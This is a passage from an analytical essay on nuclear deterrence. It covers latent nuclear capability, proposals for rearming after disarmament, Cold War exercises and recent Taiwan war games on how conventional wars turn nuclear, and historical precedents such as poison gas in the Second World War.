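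| Deterrence by doubt | the state may already have a bomb | perhaps at once | Iraq before the ground war of 1991 |

The Iraqi example shows that a country can frighten an enemy without deterring it. Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general in command, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops as they crossed the desert, but the crossing went ahead.

Fuhrmann identifies three problems with all such threats. The punishment comes late. The enemy may not believe the threat, because carrying it out would also hurt the defender, who may face sanctions for building a bomb and far worse for using one. And the preparations may provoke the attack they were meant to prevent.

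Delay can weaken a threat in several ways. An attacker may not think far enough ahead, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it imprudent to count on "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom". An attacker may also care less about a distant punishment than an immediate one, or expect to win the war or destroy the victim's nuclear plants before it has a bomb.

A rough calculation suggests that this last hope matters most. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from a successful war, *C* the harm it would suffer from nuclear retaliation, *p* the chance that the victim manages to build and use a bomb, and *d* the weight the attacker gives to a future harm compared with a present one. The attack looks worthwhile if:

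*G* > *p* × *d* × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker would gain 10 from the attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation. It discounts the future by about 10 per cent a year and expects the bomb after 18 months, so *d* is about 0.85. If the victim has a 5 per cent chance of retaliating, the expected loss is 42.5, and the attack isn't worth it. If a fast campaign cuts that chance to half a per cent, the expected loss falls to about 4, and the attack seems worth it. The discount for delay reduces the expected loss by only 15 per cent, whereas the fast campaign reduces it by 90 per cent. Fuhrmann likewise thinks a nuclear attack would be so terrible that delaying it by a year or so would be little comfort.

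On this theory, a latent state has a chance of deterring anyone only if it has plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and its enemies know about them. Such plants shorten the time needed to build a bomb, and by the time a country has them, its nuclear sites are usually too scattered to destroy easily. They also make other governments take notice. Fuhrmann compares Argentina with Belgium in the early 1980s. Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina was working on fissile material at the time, and only Argentina worried other governments.

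The stakes must also be high for the ability to rebuild to deter. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a nuclear weapon in response.

The remaining condition is restraint, which means convincing others that the country will not build a bomb unless someone attacks or threatens it. A deterrent threat always includes a promise. As Schelling put it, "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A rival that expects the country to build a bomb anyway has no reason to hold back and some reason to attack first. Deterrence by proliferation therefore requires restraint. Restraint also makes the other two kinds of threat less provocative, but it weakens deterrence by doubt, because a country that has convinced everyone it has no bomb cannot deter them with the possibility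 that it has one.

### Rivals' votes at the United Nations

To test the theory, Fuhrmann worked with research assistants and nuclear engineers to find every plant that had enriched uranium or separated plutonium, from laboratories to commercial factories. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries, according to *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on the resulting book (Fuhrmann 2024). The team may have missed some recent or secret sites, but declassified documents helped with the earlier decades.

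In one test, Fuhrmann measured how similarly rival countries voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010, and how this changed after one country in a pair gained a plant. The method, called *difference in differences*, compares the change in those pairs with the change over the same period in similar pairs without a new plant, so that a worldwide trend is not mistaken for an effect of the plant.

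The results depended on what the country seemed to want. If it was showing restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the effect lasted for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

Votes at the United Nations are useful because nearly every country votes many times a year, while wars are rare. They give a fair picture of whether two governments are drawing together or apart across a wide range of issues, but they are a poor guide to whether the two will fight. Two countries can vote the same way on trade and decolonisation and still go to war over a border. A 10 per cent rise in similarity does not mean a 10 per cent fall in the chance of war, nor does it show that a government considered attacking and decided against it because of the other side's plants.

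Cause and effect could also run the other way. A country may show restraint because its relations with a rival are already improving, or race for a bomb because those relations are getting worse. Comparing similar pairs of rivals reduces this problem, but it can't account for differences that nobody measured.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, also examines international crises and fatal military disputes, which are closer to war. Latent states that showed restraint had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably, set off arms races and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants.

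Fuhrmann treats the statistics as secondary to the book's twenty case studies. The statistics measure what a latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Even officials of the same rival government can hold different beliefs, as Israeli officials have about Iran.

Every crisis in the data also took place while at least one country had nuclear weapons, and some of the latent states had American protection. A rival may have held back because it feared the United States more than it feared a bomb that did not yet exist.

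### When the war has already started

A disarmed great power could show restraint in peacetime by admitting inspectors and not working on warheads. A war with another great power would probably end both, just as the bombing of Iran ended inspections there.

War would also destroy each side's implicit promise to stay disarmed as long as nobody attacked it, and deterrence by proliferation depends on that promise. Once the fighting started, each would claim that the other had attacked, and neither would have much reason to believe that its enemy was still holding back from rearming. Fuhrmann compares breakout to a powerful card that a country can play only once. A country would be most likely to attempt breakout during a great-power war.

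Fuhrmann's favourable results therefore suggest how a latent state might avoid a crisis, but the unfavourable ones, which include preventive attacks and arms races, are a better guide to what would follow if a great-power war broke out anyway.

Deterrence by delayed attack might still have some effect during the war. Each side could limit its aims to avoid giving the other a reason to use a bomb later. Governments tend to consider nuclear weapons only when a war has gone on for a long time and is going badly. President Nixon's nuclear alert over Vietnam came in October 1969, about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. In four years, a country could build a bomb from a fairly poor start. But an enemy that expects this could protect itself either by limiting its aims or by trying to destroy the plants while there is time. Its choice would depend largely on how well the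 plants could survive an attack.

Fuhrmann thinks the findings give some reason to believe that disarmed powers could deter each other, but says the book alone cannot answer whether the world would be safer. The ability to build a bomb would help against a fast invasion meant to overthrow a government only if the bomb could probably be built within days.

### Agreeing in advance how to rearm

The ability to rebuild can deter only if a treaty protects it. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution supports abolishing nuclear weapons only if countries can reverse the decision. Under his proposed treaty, governments would destroy all their nuclear weapons and keep no fissile material ready for use, but they would have detailed plans for rebuilding. The United States would keep access to dormant facilities, perhaps at Los Alamos, and be able to produce a modest number of warheads within months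 of deciding to do so. Other countries could do the same.

The treaty would also specify when a country could rearm. One ground would be another country's violation, and O'Hanlon would sometimes accept strong suspicion without proof. He would also allow rearmament if another country developed an extremely deadly biological weapon, and possibly even if it committed genocide with conventional weapons. A government that suspected a violation could take its intelligence to the UN Security Council. If the council rejected the evidence, the United States would reserve the right to rearm anyway, under the UN Charter's self-defence article.

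Agreed rules would help other governments tell lawful rearmament from cheating, and a debate in the Security Council would give everyone some warning. But the list of permitted reasons is long, and a government that wanted to rearm could probably find one that fitted. If the United States could overrule the council, Russia and China would surely claim the same right. The rules might calm suspicion in the months before a war, but they would do much less once great powers were fighting.

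A treaty could also allow countries to bury and disperse what they would need to rebuild. Fuhrmann points out that Brazil's nine sensitive fuel facilities are spread across four states, while Israeli officials were confident in 2007 that everything in Syria that mattered for a bomb was at a single site. Small equipment can be hidden. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. But if equipment were hidden well enough to survive an attack, inspectors wouldn't be able to find it either.

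### Making rearmament slow

Other proposals would make rebuilding as slow as possible, most directly by closing the plants that produce fissile material. Countries have taken about ten years on average to produce large amounts of it, and only 7 of the 18 that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges succeeded. Closing the plants would probably gain less time against a great power than these figures suggest. Fuhrmann suggests that a highly industrialised country without such a plant could build a bomb in perhaps less than a year if it made this its top priority. No country has come close to that, and the five early programmes took at least three years, but modern industry might make it possible.

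Closing the plants would be controversial. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments want more nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. Fuhrmann worries much less about power stations than about fuel plants, so a treaty could permit power stations and restrict fuel plants. But most reactors need enriched fuel, and somebody would have to make it. Governments would then have to decide whose territory the fuel plants should stand on, a question the Acheson-Lilienthal committee tried to answer in 1946.

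States can also dispose of existing weapons material. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from retired weapons and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Anyone who wanted to use that uranium in a bomb would have to enrich it again.

Ritchie would go further and unmake the whole weapons programme, including the beliefs that justify it. A halted programme can be restarted, but reviving it is much harder once its staff have dispersed, its buildings are gone and most people find its purpose shameful, just as a modern state would find it very hard to bring back slavery.

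His best evidence is American nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, but in 1993 President Clinton ordered the government to stay able to test underground within two to three years. The laboratories assigned staff to the task, ran exercises and kept a list of retired experts. In 2001 the Bush administration set out to cut the time to 18 months. Yet a study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet its timetable. The test teams had broken up and much of the equipment had fallen out of use. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the country would have to reinvent the whole process.

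The United States let much of the capacity decay even though it wanted to preserve the skill, had plenty of money and still had thousands of warheads to look after. This is a problem for Schell and O'Hanlon, because a government that had renounced nuclear weapons would find it harder to attract good people to a programme it hoped never to use. Ritchie concludes that we should be sceptical of claims that states could stay ready to rebuild quickly.

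The example has limits, though. A full test with scientific instruments requires about fifteen specialities, but in 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that a simple test would take only six to ten months if the government waived some of the usual rules. A country at war might not test at all. Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee lasting disarmament. Because a crude bomb is easier to rebuild than a compact warhead, dismantling the weapons complex would delay the first bomb less than it would delay the return of a modern arsenal.

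### Keeping the capacity or removing it

Schell's plan needs the capacity to survive, and Ritchie's needs it to fade. A treaty can't fully do both.

| Approach | Time to a first bomb | Why a cheat might hold back | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazarr's virtual arsenals | days or weeks | rivals would catch up quickly | a race in every crisis |
| O'Hanlon's plans for rebuilding | months | rivals could lawfully rearm | too many excuses to rearm |
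| Ritchie's dismantling of the whole complex | probably years | the work would be slow, and others might discover it | a long monopoly for whoever finished first |

The long monopoly follows from the earlier calculation that the average gap is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the build times. If the standard deviation is always about a sixth of the build time, which is only a guess, then a six-month rebuild has a standard deviation of one month and an average gap of about five weeks. For a five-year rebuild, the standard deviation is ten months and the average gap is about eleven months. A slower race is easier to stop, but if nobody stops it, the winner will have the only bomb for longer.

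Skills might also fade unevenly. A country with a large nuclear power industry or nuclear-powered submarines would keep more of these skills than a country without, and a country that secretly went on training weapon designers would keep the most. Schell was counting on rivals being able to respond, but that country's rivals would have lost the ability.

Müller nevertheless accepts the capacity to rebuild only as a stage on the way to fuller disarmament. In essays that Ford cites, he argues that permanent virtual arsenals would "reinforce the mentality that nuclear war is possible at any time" and preserve institutions with an interest in preventing the final step.

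George Perkovich and James Acton, who edited a 2009 debate on abolition, recorded a further complaint that countries which have never had nuclear weapons would see a privileged group keeping most of the advantages of having them. Ford, however, citing their study among others, says there is now wide agreement that states would insist on some insurance against a treaty's failure. This seems realistic, because governments that distrusted each other enough to build thousands of warheads would be unlikely to give up the warheads and the means of replacing them in one step.

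Müller proposes instead to make great-power rivalry less dangerous. His model is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted each other constantly after the Napoleonic wars and showed restraint in crises. Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?*, say the idea deserves much more attention, partly because it shows that abolition would not require a world government. Schell, who had wanted states to deter each other with their weapons factories, agreed by then that the United States, Russia and China would have to reach an understanding to disarm and stay disarmed.

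The powers would have to decide whether to give up the ability to rebuild long before they knew whether such a concert would work. If it worked, they would have little use for the ability and could let it fade. But a war between great powers would mean that the concert had already failed, and each would then wish it had kept the ability.

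## How a conventional war turns nuclear when both sides are armed

Great powers that had kept their nuclear weapons would not need to rebuild them, and the first nuclear attack could come within an hour of the first shot. Missiles can fly between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. American launch procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones.

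Some nuclear powers would be slower to ready their weapons. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024), a study based on war games about an invasion of Taiwan, estimates that China might need a week to get a single stored warhead ready to fire and about a month for the whole arsenal.

Leaders who start a war with conventional weapons presumably hope to finish it without using nuclear ones. The war turns nuclear only if something changes their minds or takes the decision away from them.

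### Using a few weapons to stop a defeat

The losing side has the most reason to use nuclear weapons first. Lieber argues in *The dangers of nuclear escalation have not receded* that any rational leader would consider nuclear weapons if the regime or the leader's own life were at stake. During the Cold War, most planners expected NATO to be the losing side in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 1986 that NATO generally conceded that its conventional forces were inferior, which left the Soviet Union little reason to use nuclear weapons first.

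A losing government might use nuclear weapons to destroy the enemy's army or to frighten the enemy into a ceasefire. Destroying an army takes more than a few weapons. By Cancian's figures, opening a 30-kilometre gap in a line of dug-in troops would take fifteen 10-kiloton weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In rural Taiwan, they would kill or injure about 72,000 civilians. A much smaller attack would have to work mainly by frightening the enemy, so its success would depend on how the enemy responded.

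### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

A war could also turn nuclear without either side planning it. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions that they "neither intend nor wish to make". The article focused on NATO's northern flank, near the bases of the Soviet Union's missile submarines. If NATO attacked the Soviet fleet there with conventional weapons, it might also sink submarines the Soviets relied on for nuclear retaliation. Soviet leaders could not be sure whether this was an accident or the start of an attempt to disarm them.

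Talmadge (2017) applied this reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* American attacks on Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could make China's leaders fear for their ability to retaliate, and in wartime they would probably assume the worst. Limited nuclear use might then look like their least bad option. In an essay republished in Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, Talmadge added that the United States would almost certainly destroy some Chinese nuclear capability if it fought as it has for the last thirty years. For example, its navy would hunt the Chinese attack submarines blockading Taiwan and might sink one that carried nuclear missiles.

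Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, objected that Talmadge assumed an immediate, full-scale American air assault. In his reply, published as Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he argued that the threshold for nuclear use was very high and the chance of it very small. The disagreement is partly about how the United States would fight, which an American president could decide in advance.

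Satellites and radars create a similar danger because many of them serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article by James Acton, describes two ways attacks on such systems could start a nuclear war. One is *misinterpreted warning*. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States also detect conventional missiles fired at targets in Europe. Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get past European defences, but Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that to the United States "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

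The other is the *damage-limitation window*. A government that hopes to limit the harm from a nuclear attack, by destroying some of the enemy's missiles first or shooting others down, needs working sensors. If it is losing them, it may feel it has to act while it still can.

### Firing before the other side does

Fear of an imminent nuclear attack can push a government to use nuclear weapons first, even when it is winning the conventional war. Soviet officers rehearsed this situation in April 1973. The exercise is one of many described in the CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Employment of Nuclear Weapons in a Conflict with NATO* (1978), a declassified memorandum compiled from secret Warsaw Pact records.

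In the exercise, NATO attacked but was soon retreating. After three and a half days it set off five nuclear mines to slow two Soviet armies, and five and a half hours later it fired three nuclear missiles. The Soviet side recognised these attacks as limited. It was still advancing, so it did not reply with nuclear weapons. Then intelligence reported that NATO was bringing its nuclear launchers to full readiness, moving chemical weapons out of storage and inoculating its troops against biological agents. Soviet staff expected about 350 nuclear strikes and launched a massive attack first, on the fifth day. NATO's strike came at almost the same time.

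A secure second-strike force should make this haste unnecessary, but NATO was expected to target airfields, command posts and tanks. If the Soviet Union had waited, it could have lost the battle in Germany while keeping its ability to destroy American cities.

### Commanders who can fire without asking

Political leaders may also lose control of the decision. In the Cold War, NATO kept short-range nuclear weapons close to the front, where an advancing army could have overrun them within days. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Cancian notes that American strategy in Europe rested partly on a deliberate risk that somebody would use nuclear weapons without a president's order. The risk made the threat to defend Europe more believable, because an attacker could not count on a president backing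 down.

Documents in the CIA memorandum show that Soviet planners worried their own officers might use nuclear weapons without authorisation in the heat of battle, especially in units out of contact with headquarters. The proposed remedies included codes to authenticate orders, devices to block unauthorised launches, and keeping launchers below full readiness for as long as possible. Each remedy would also slow an authorised attack. FAS observed that this conflict between political control and military readiness stays hidden in peacetime but would become a practical problem as soon as NATO seriously considered nuclear use.

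Delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons shortens the time to nuclear use because fewer people have to agree. Civilian control is now fairly strong in both the United States and China, so this danger is probably smaller than it was in Europe in the 1960s, though a war that cut communications would test that control.

### How long Cold War planners expected to wait

The Warsaw Pact's 1964 plan left almost no time for conventional fighting. It assumed that both sides would use nuclear weapons routinely while Soviet-led armies advanced as far as the Lyon area of France within nine days, according to the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe*.

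By 1970 Soviet planners thought that a period of conventional fighting would probably come first. It was short in nearly every exercise:

| Exercise | Conventional fighting before nuclear use |
|---|---|
| War game in south-eastern Europe, July 1970 | 3 days |
| Staff exercise in Czechoslovakia, February 1971 | 3 days |
| Exercise in Romania, March 1971 | until the seventh day |
| General Staff exercise, March 1972 | 3 days |
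| General Staff exercise, April 1973 | 3½ days |
| General Staff exercise, February 1974 | about 2 days in central Europe |
| NATO's Able Archer exercise, November 1983 | 5 days |

All but the last of these exercises come from the CIA memorandum. In most of the exercises, NATO used nuclear weapons first because it was losing. The Warsaw Pact side attacked NATO's nuclear forces throughout the conventional phase. In the July 1970 game, it sank two of NATO's three aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean and five of its six missile submarines there before either side used a nuclear weapon. Posen later warned that a conventional campaign could damage nuclear forces unintentionally, whereas the Soviet side in these exercises attacked them deliberately.

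NATO's Able Archer exercise followed a similar timetable. In the scenario, the enemy attacked on 4 November 1983, and on 9 November NATO carried out an "initial limited use of nuclear weapons" with its political leaders' permission (National Security Archive, 2016). This failed to stop the attack, and commanders then used nuclear weapons on a larger scale. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's American commander, had already said in The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)* (1981) that the use of nuclear weapons in Europe would escalate to the strategic level "very quickly".

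These timetables are unreliable as forecasts because the exercises' organisers had a reason to keep the conventional phase short. Staff could practise nuclear operations only if the imaginary war turned nuclear before the exercise ended. The memorandum also describes its conclusions as preliminary. But both alliances trained for a war in which nuclear use would come within a week, and armies in a real crisis tend to do what they have practised.

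Escalation after the first use varied more. In the March 1972 exercise, small Soviet strikes grew into a massive attack within two days. In the February 1974 exercise, the Soviet side held back in central Europe for several days after NATO's first nuclear strikes.

### Fifteen invasions of Taiwan

The most useful recent evidence comes from a study by Cancian, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published with MIT researchers in December 2024. The researchers ran a war game 15 times, with 85 participants from government, the armed forces, universities and research institutes. In each game, China invaded Taiwan in 2028 and the United States intervened. Each turn covered three and a half days, and probability tables determined the results of battles. The researchers varied how freely American forces could strike the Chinese mainland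 and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

The players acted as regional military commanders, who could recommend nuclear use to their political leaders. The organisers played those leaders and approved every request so that they could study what followed, but they did not tell the players in advance that they would do so.

In eight games a team used nuclear weapons to destroy something on the ground or at sea:

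| Day of the war | First user | First target | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | United States | Chinese nuclear forces | ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| 12 | China | the Taiwanese leadership's bunker | general nuclear war |
| 14 | China | Taiwanese troops | general nuclear war |
| 15 | China | air bases in Japan, military targets on Taiwan | ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
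| 15 | China | Taiwanese troops | ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| 21 | China | American warships | general nuclear war |
| 31 | China | Taiwanese troops | China lost its foothold on Taiwan |
| 36 | China | Taiwanese troops | ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |

The median is day 15. In two games, including the one in the table where China attacked troops on day 14, China also opened the war with a nuclear explosion high above Taiwan. Such a burst damages electronics but does not kill people directly. If it counts as a nuclear attack, the time to first use in those two games was less than a day, but both wars then continued with conventional weapons for two weeks or more. In a third game, China set off a burst of this kind over the Pacific on day 22 and used no other nuclear weapons. Only five of the 15 games had no nuclear explosion.

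The usual cause of nuclear use was a failing invasion. China's teams did well at first, but then lost so many ships that they could no longer supply the troops they had landed. Of the twelve teams that reached this crisis, seven used nuclear weapons against the enemy's forces or leaders, and five accepted a ceasefire and withdrew. The one American team that used nuclear weapons first had been shocked by its early losses and wrongly believed it was losing. Its attack on China's nuclear forces used more than a thousand warheads and would probably have killed at least 10 million people immediately.

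In the wargames, attacks on nuclear forces did not have the effect that Talmadge feared. American teams sank Chinese missile submarines in two games and destroyed nuclear warheads in another while attacking conventional missiles. One American team deliberately used conventional weapons against every Chinese nuclear launcher it could reach. China's teams always concluded that they still had enough weapons to retaliate. This is evidence against the theory, but the losses were modest. Talmadge's argument also depends on leaders misjudging events in the confusion of war, and the players had a clearer view than those leaders would.

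### Why a losing side might gamble

The researchers called China's behaviour *gambling for resurrection*, which means taking a huge risk to escape a defeat that already looks certain. A simple calculation shows when this might make sense to a leader. Let *L* be the leader's loss from accepting defeat, *N* the loss from a general nuclear war, *w* the chance that nuclear use rescues the campaign and *e* the chance that it leads to general nuclear war. Otherwise the leader is defeated anyway. Counting a rescue as no loss at all, the gamble looks worthwhile if:

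*e* × *N* + (1 − *w* − *e*) × *L* < *L*

This simplifies to *N* < *L* × (*w* + *e*) / *e*. Of the seven games in which China went first, three ended with a Chinese foothold on Taiwan, three in general nuclear war and one in defeat. A leader who expected those odds would find the gamble worthwhile only if general nuclear war were less than twice as bad as defeat. Nuclear war would be far worse than that for a country, but it might not be for a leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps life, after a defeat.

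A ceasefire offer that lets the losing leader survive reduces *L* in the formula, which makes the gamble less attractive. Cancian found that American diplomacy was much more important than nuclear threats in persuading China's teams not to gamble.

### What other games found

Other war games also link nuclear use to desperation, but their results differ on how China would respond to attacks on its mainland. In one of two exercises by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), China's team responded to such attacks by firing a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam. In the CSIS games, attacks on ordinary military targets on the mainland never led a Chinese team even to consider nuclear use. Neither Chinese team in the 2023 exercises wanted to use nuclear weapons early in the war, and two later exercises (CNAS 2024) suggested that a long war would make limited nuclear use more appealing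 to China.

In a newer game, the United States was the desperate side. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a 15-player exercise that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, ran in October 2025. The game began three weeks into a war set in 2030. China was winning, and its team never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first. By the last of four turns, the American team had almost run out of precision weapons and jet fuel, and it attacked Chinese air bases with nuclear bombs and missiles.

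Keay and Peters present this as a calculated use of nuclear weapons rather than gambling for resurrection. That distinction seems overstated, since the American team was running out of conventional means and losing the battle for the island. After the game, every participant agreed that imminent conventional defeat in a high-intensity regional war could justify using nuclear weapons first. The Heritage Foundation (2026) also had the language model GPT-5.1 play variants of the scenario 100 times each, but those runs are weak evidence about what human leaders would do.

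None of these games measures how likely nuclear use is. Cancian warns against inferring a 53 per cent chance from eight of 15 games turning nuclear. Real political leaders would probably refuse some of the requests that the organisers approved. The CSIS games come closest to showing what might happen if regional commanders could decide for themselves. Only about a quarter of the people playing China were experts on the country, and several of those experts thought its leaders would find a nuclear attack on Taiwan abhorrent because they regard the Taiwanese as compatriots.

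The players also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them bolder than real leaders. Many still said they were committed to avoiding nuclear use, partly because of the *nuclear taboo*, the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable. And the designers chose what kind of war to play. CSIS's next game, from July 2025, was about a blockade of Taiwan, which the authors had thought less likely to lead to nuclear use.

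The timing of nuclear use may be somewhat more informative than its frequency, because it depended on how quickly the invading force ran out of ships and supplies, which the researchers modelled in detail. But the timing would differ in another war, and a stalemate might never make either side desperate enough to gamble.

### What a second-strike force can prevent

The games support the idea that striking first gains little against an enemy that can still retaliate. Matthew Cancian (2025), a co-author of the CSIS study, reports in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that the United States launched large nuclear attacks on China's nuclear forces in two of the games. China's surviving mobile missiles were still enough to hit the American homeland and secure a foothold on Taiwan. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that even a few surviving weapons would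 deter, because they could do so much damage. China's teams reasoned in much the same way. They cared whether they could retaliate, and American superiority in numbers made no difference to them.

But seven of those teams used nuclear weapons even though they knew the United States could devastate China. They expected China's second-strike force to deter the United States from retaliating against Chinese cities. In three games they were wrong, and general nuclear war followed. A force that protects a country from a disarming attack can therefore also make its leaders more willing to launch a limited nuclear attack.

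Real Chinese strategists may be more cautious than the players. For *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) studied Chinese writings and interviewed members of China's strategic community. They found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, and this doubt should discourage leaders from even limited nuclear use. If a leader thinks that one bomb will probably lead to hundreds, *e* in the formula is close to one, and the gamble makes sense only if defeat is about as bad as annihilation.

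The same fear gives leaders a reason to stop a war early or not start one. Five Chinese teams in crisis stopped, and one American team accepted a bad settlement on day 20 partly because it did not want to use nuclear weapons. The games cannot show how many wars deterrence prevents, because each began after an invasion.

### Gas in the Second World War

Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought an all-out war with each other. The nearest precedent is the Second World War in Europe, when the main enemies all had poison gas but, apart from isolated incidents, did not use it in battle. Both sides had used it on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use but not its possession, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas if it was used against them.

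Restraint over the use of gas in the Second World War could have failed. In 1940 Britain prepared to use mustard gas against German troops if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, but German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had something similar. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard bombs. The accidental release killed dozens of people but did not start a gas war.

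Hitler's government kept fighting until Soviet troops were in the middle of Berlin, but it never used nerve gas against them. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation for this than moral objections. Allied bombers could by then reach any German city, and the same government was murdering millions of people with gas in extermination camps. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not respond with gas. The United States likewise used the atomic bomb against Japan when Japan had none.

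Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States for a gas attack, and American officers proposed using gas against the defenders of Pacific islands, but the government did not allow it. Dislike of gas as a weapon and the legal ban probably also contributed.

The gas precedent shows that a losing government can have a terrible weapon throughout a total war and not use it, so a zero rebuild time need not mean early use. But it is an imperfect guide to nuclear war. Soldiers had masks, and gas often slowed an attacker's own advance. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect. Not using gas therefore hurt a losing side much less than not using nuclear weapons would. Neither side could hope to destroy the other's gas in a single surprise attack,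 so neither had to use it quickly for fear of losing it. But nuclear retaliation would be far worse than retaliation with gas, which ought to make leaders more cautious. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Comparing the clocks

The CSIS games suggest a way to compare an armed world with a disarmed one. Suppose leaders use nuclear weapons only when they are losing badly, and they reach that point on day 15 of the war. An armed state can fire that day. A disarmed state that began rebuilding on the first day can fire on day 15 or when its first bomb is ready, whichever is later.

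| Starting point | First bomb ready | Use only when losing | Use as soon as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | already | day 15 | day 1 |
| Disarmed, with parts in storage | day 10 | day 15 | day 10 |
| Disarmed, with fuel plants only | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |

The rebuild times are invented examples from within the earlier ranges. If a state could reassemble its weapons in ten days, disarmament would not delay nuclear use in a war where leaders waited until they were losing. If the state had only fuel plants, disarmament would delay use by more than five months, and the war might end in that time.

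Miles expects leaders in a disarmed world to be more willing to use nuclear weapons than leaders of armed states. If so, a state with stored parts might use its first bomb on day 10 of a war in which armed states might have waited until day 15 or never fired. But armed states could fire on the first day, so surviving knowledge cannot make nuclear use possible any earlier than existing weapons do.

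## Wars of nuclear-armed states since 1945

Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since 1945, and in nearly all of them a leader could have ordered a nuclear attack within days of the first shot. None has done so. Schelling counted "some eight wars" up to 2009 in which one side had nuclear weapons. He left out several smaller ones, and others have begun since. A longer list has sixteen:

| Armed state | Wars on Schelling's list | Other wars up to 2026 |
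|---|---|---|
| United States | Korea, Vietnam, Iraq in 1991 and 2003, Afghanistan | Kosovo 1999, Libya 2011, Iran 2025 to 2026 |
| Soviet Union or Russia | Afghanistan | Georgia 2008, Ukraine |
| Britain | Falklands 1982 | Suez 1956 |
| Israel | Egypt and Syria 1973 | Lebanon 1982 |
| China | none | Vietnam 1979 |

The total depends on the definition of war. For example, France was still fighting in Algeria when it tested its first bomb in 1960, and Israel has fought Hamas and Hezbollah several times.

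Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other, but only in limited clashes: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and May 2025. No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war.

The sixteen one-sided wars have some bearing on a disarmed world, because the winner of a race to rearm would for a while be a nuclear-armed state fighting one without nuclear weapons. Schelling feared that the winner would use its first bombs at once. No nuclear-armed state in that position has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but how reassuring this is depends on why those states held back.

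### Korea, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War came closest to a great-power war. The United States fought China, which was poor but had an enormous army, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against the Americans. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier and had only a few.

In November 1950 a Chinese offensive drove the American-led forces out of North Korea. President Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under "active consideration", and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed enough to fly to Washington. In April 1951 Truman let the air force take custody of nine atomic bombs and sent bombers to the Pacific. That autumn, American crews flew practice runs over North Korea with dummy bombs. They found that enemy troops rarely gathered in large enough numbers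 for long enough to make a good target.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes the American debate over using atomic bombs in the Korean War in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Military planners saw few suitable targets and wanted to save the bombs for a possible war in Europe. Some feared that if the bombs failed to stop the Chinese army, they would no longer deter anyone. The Soviet Union might also have retaliated against Japan or the crowded port of Pusan, through which most American supplies came. Officials also worried about how people in Asia would react if the United States dropped atomic bombs on Asians again.

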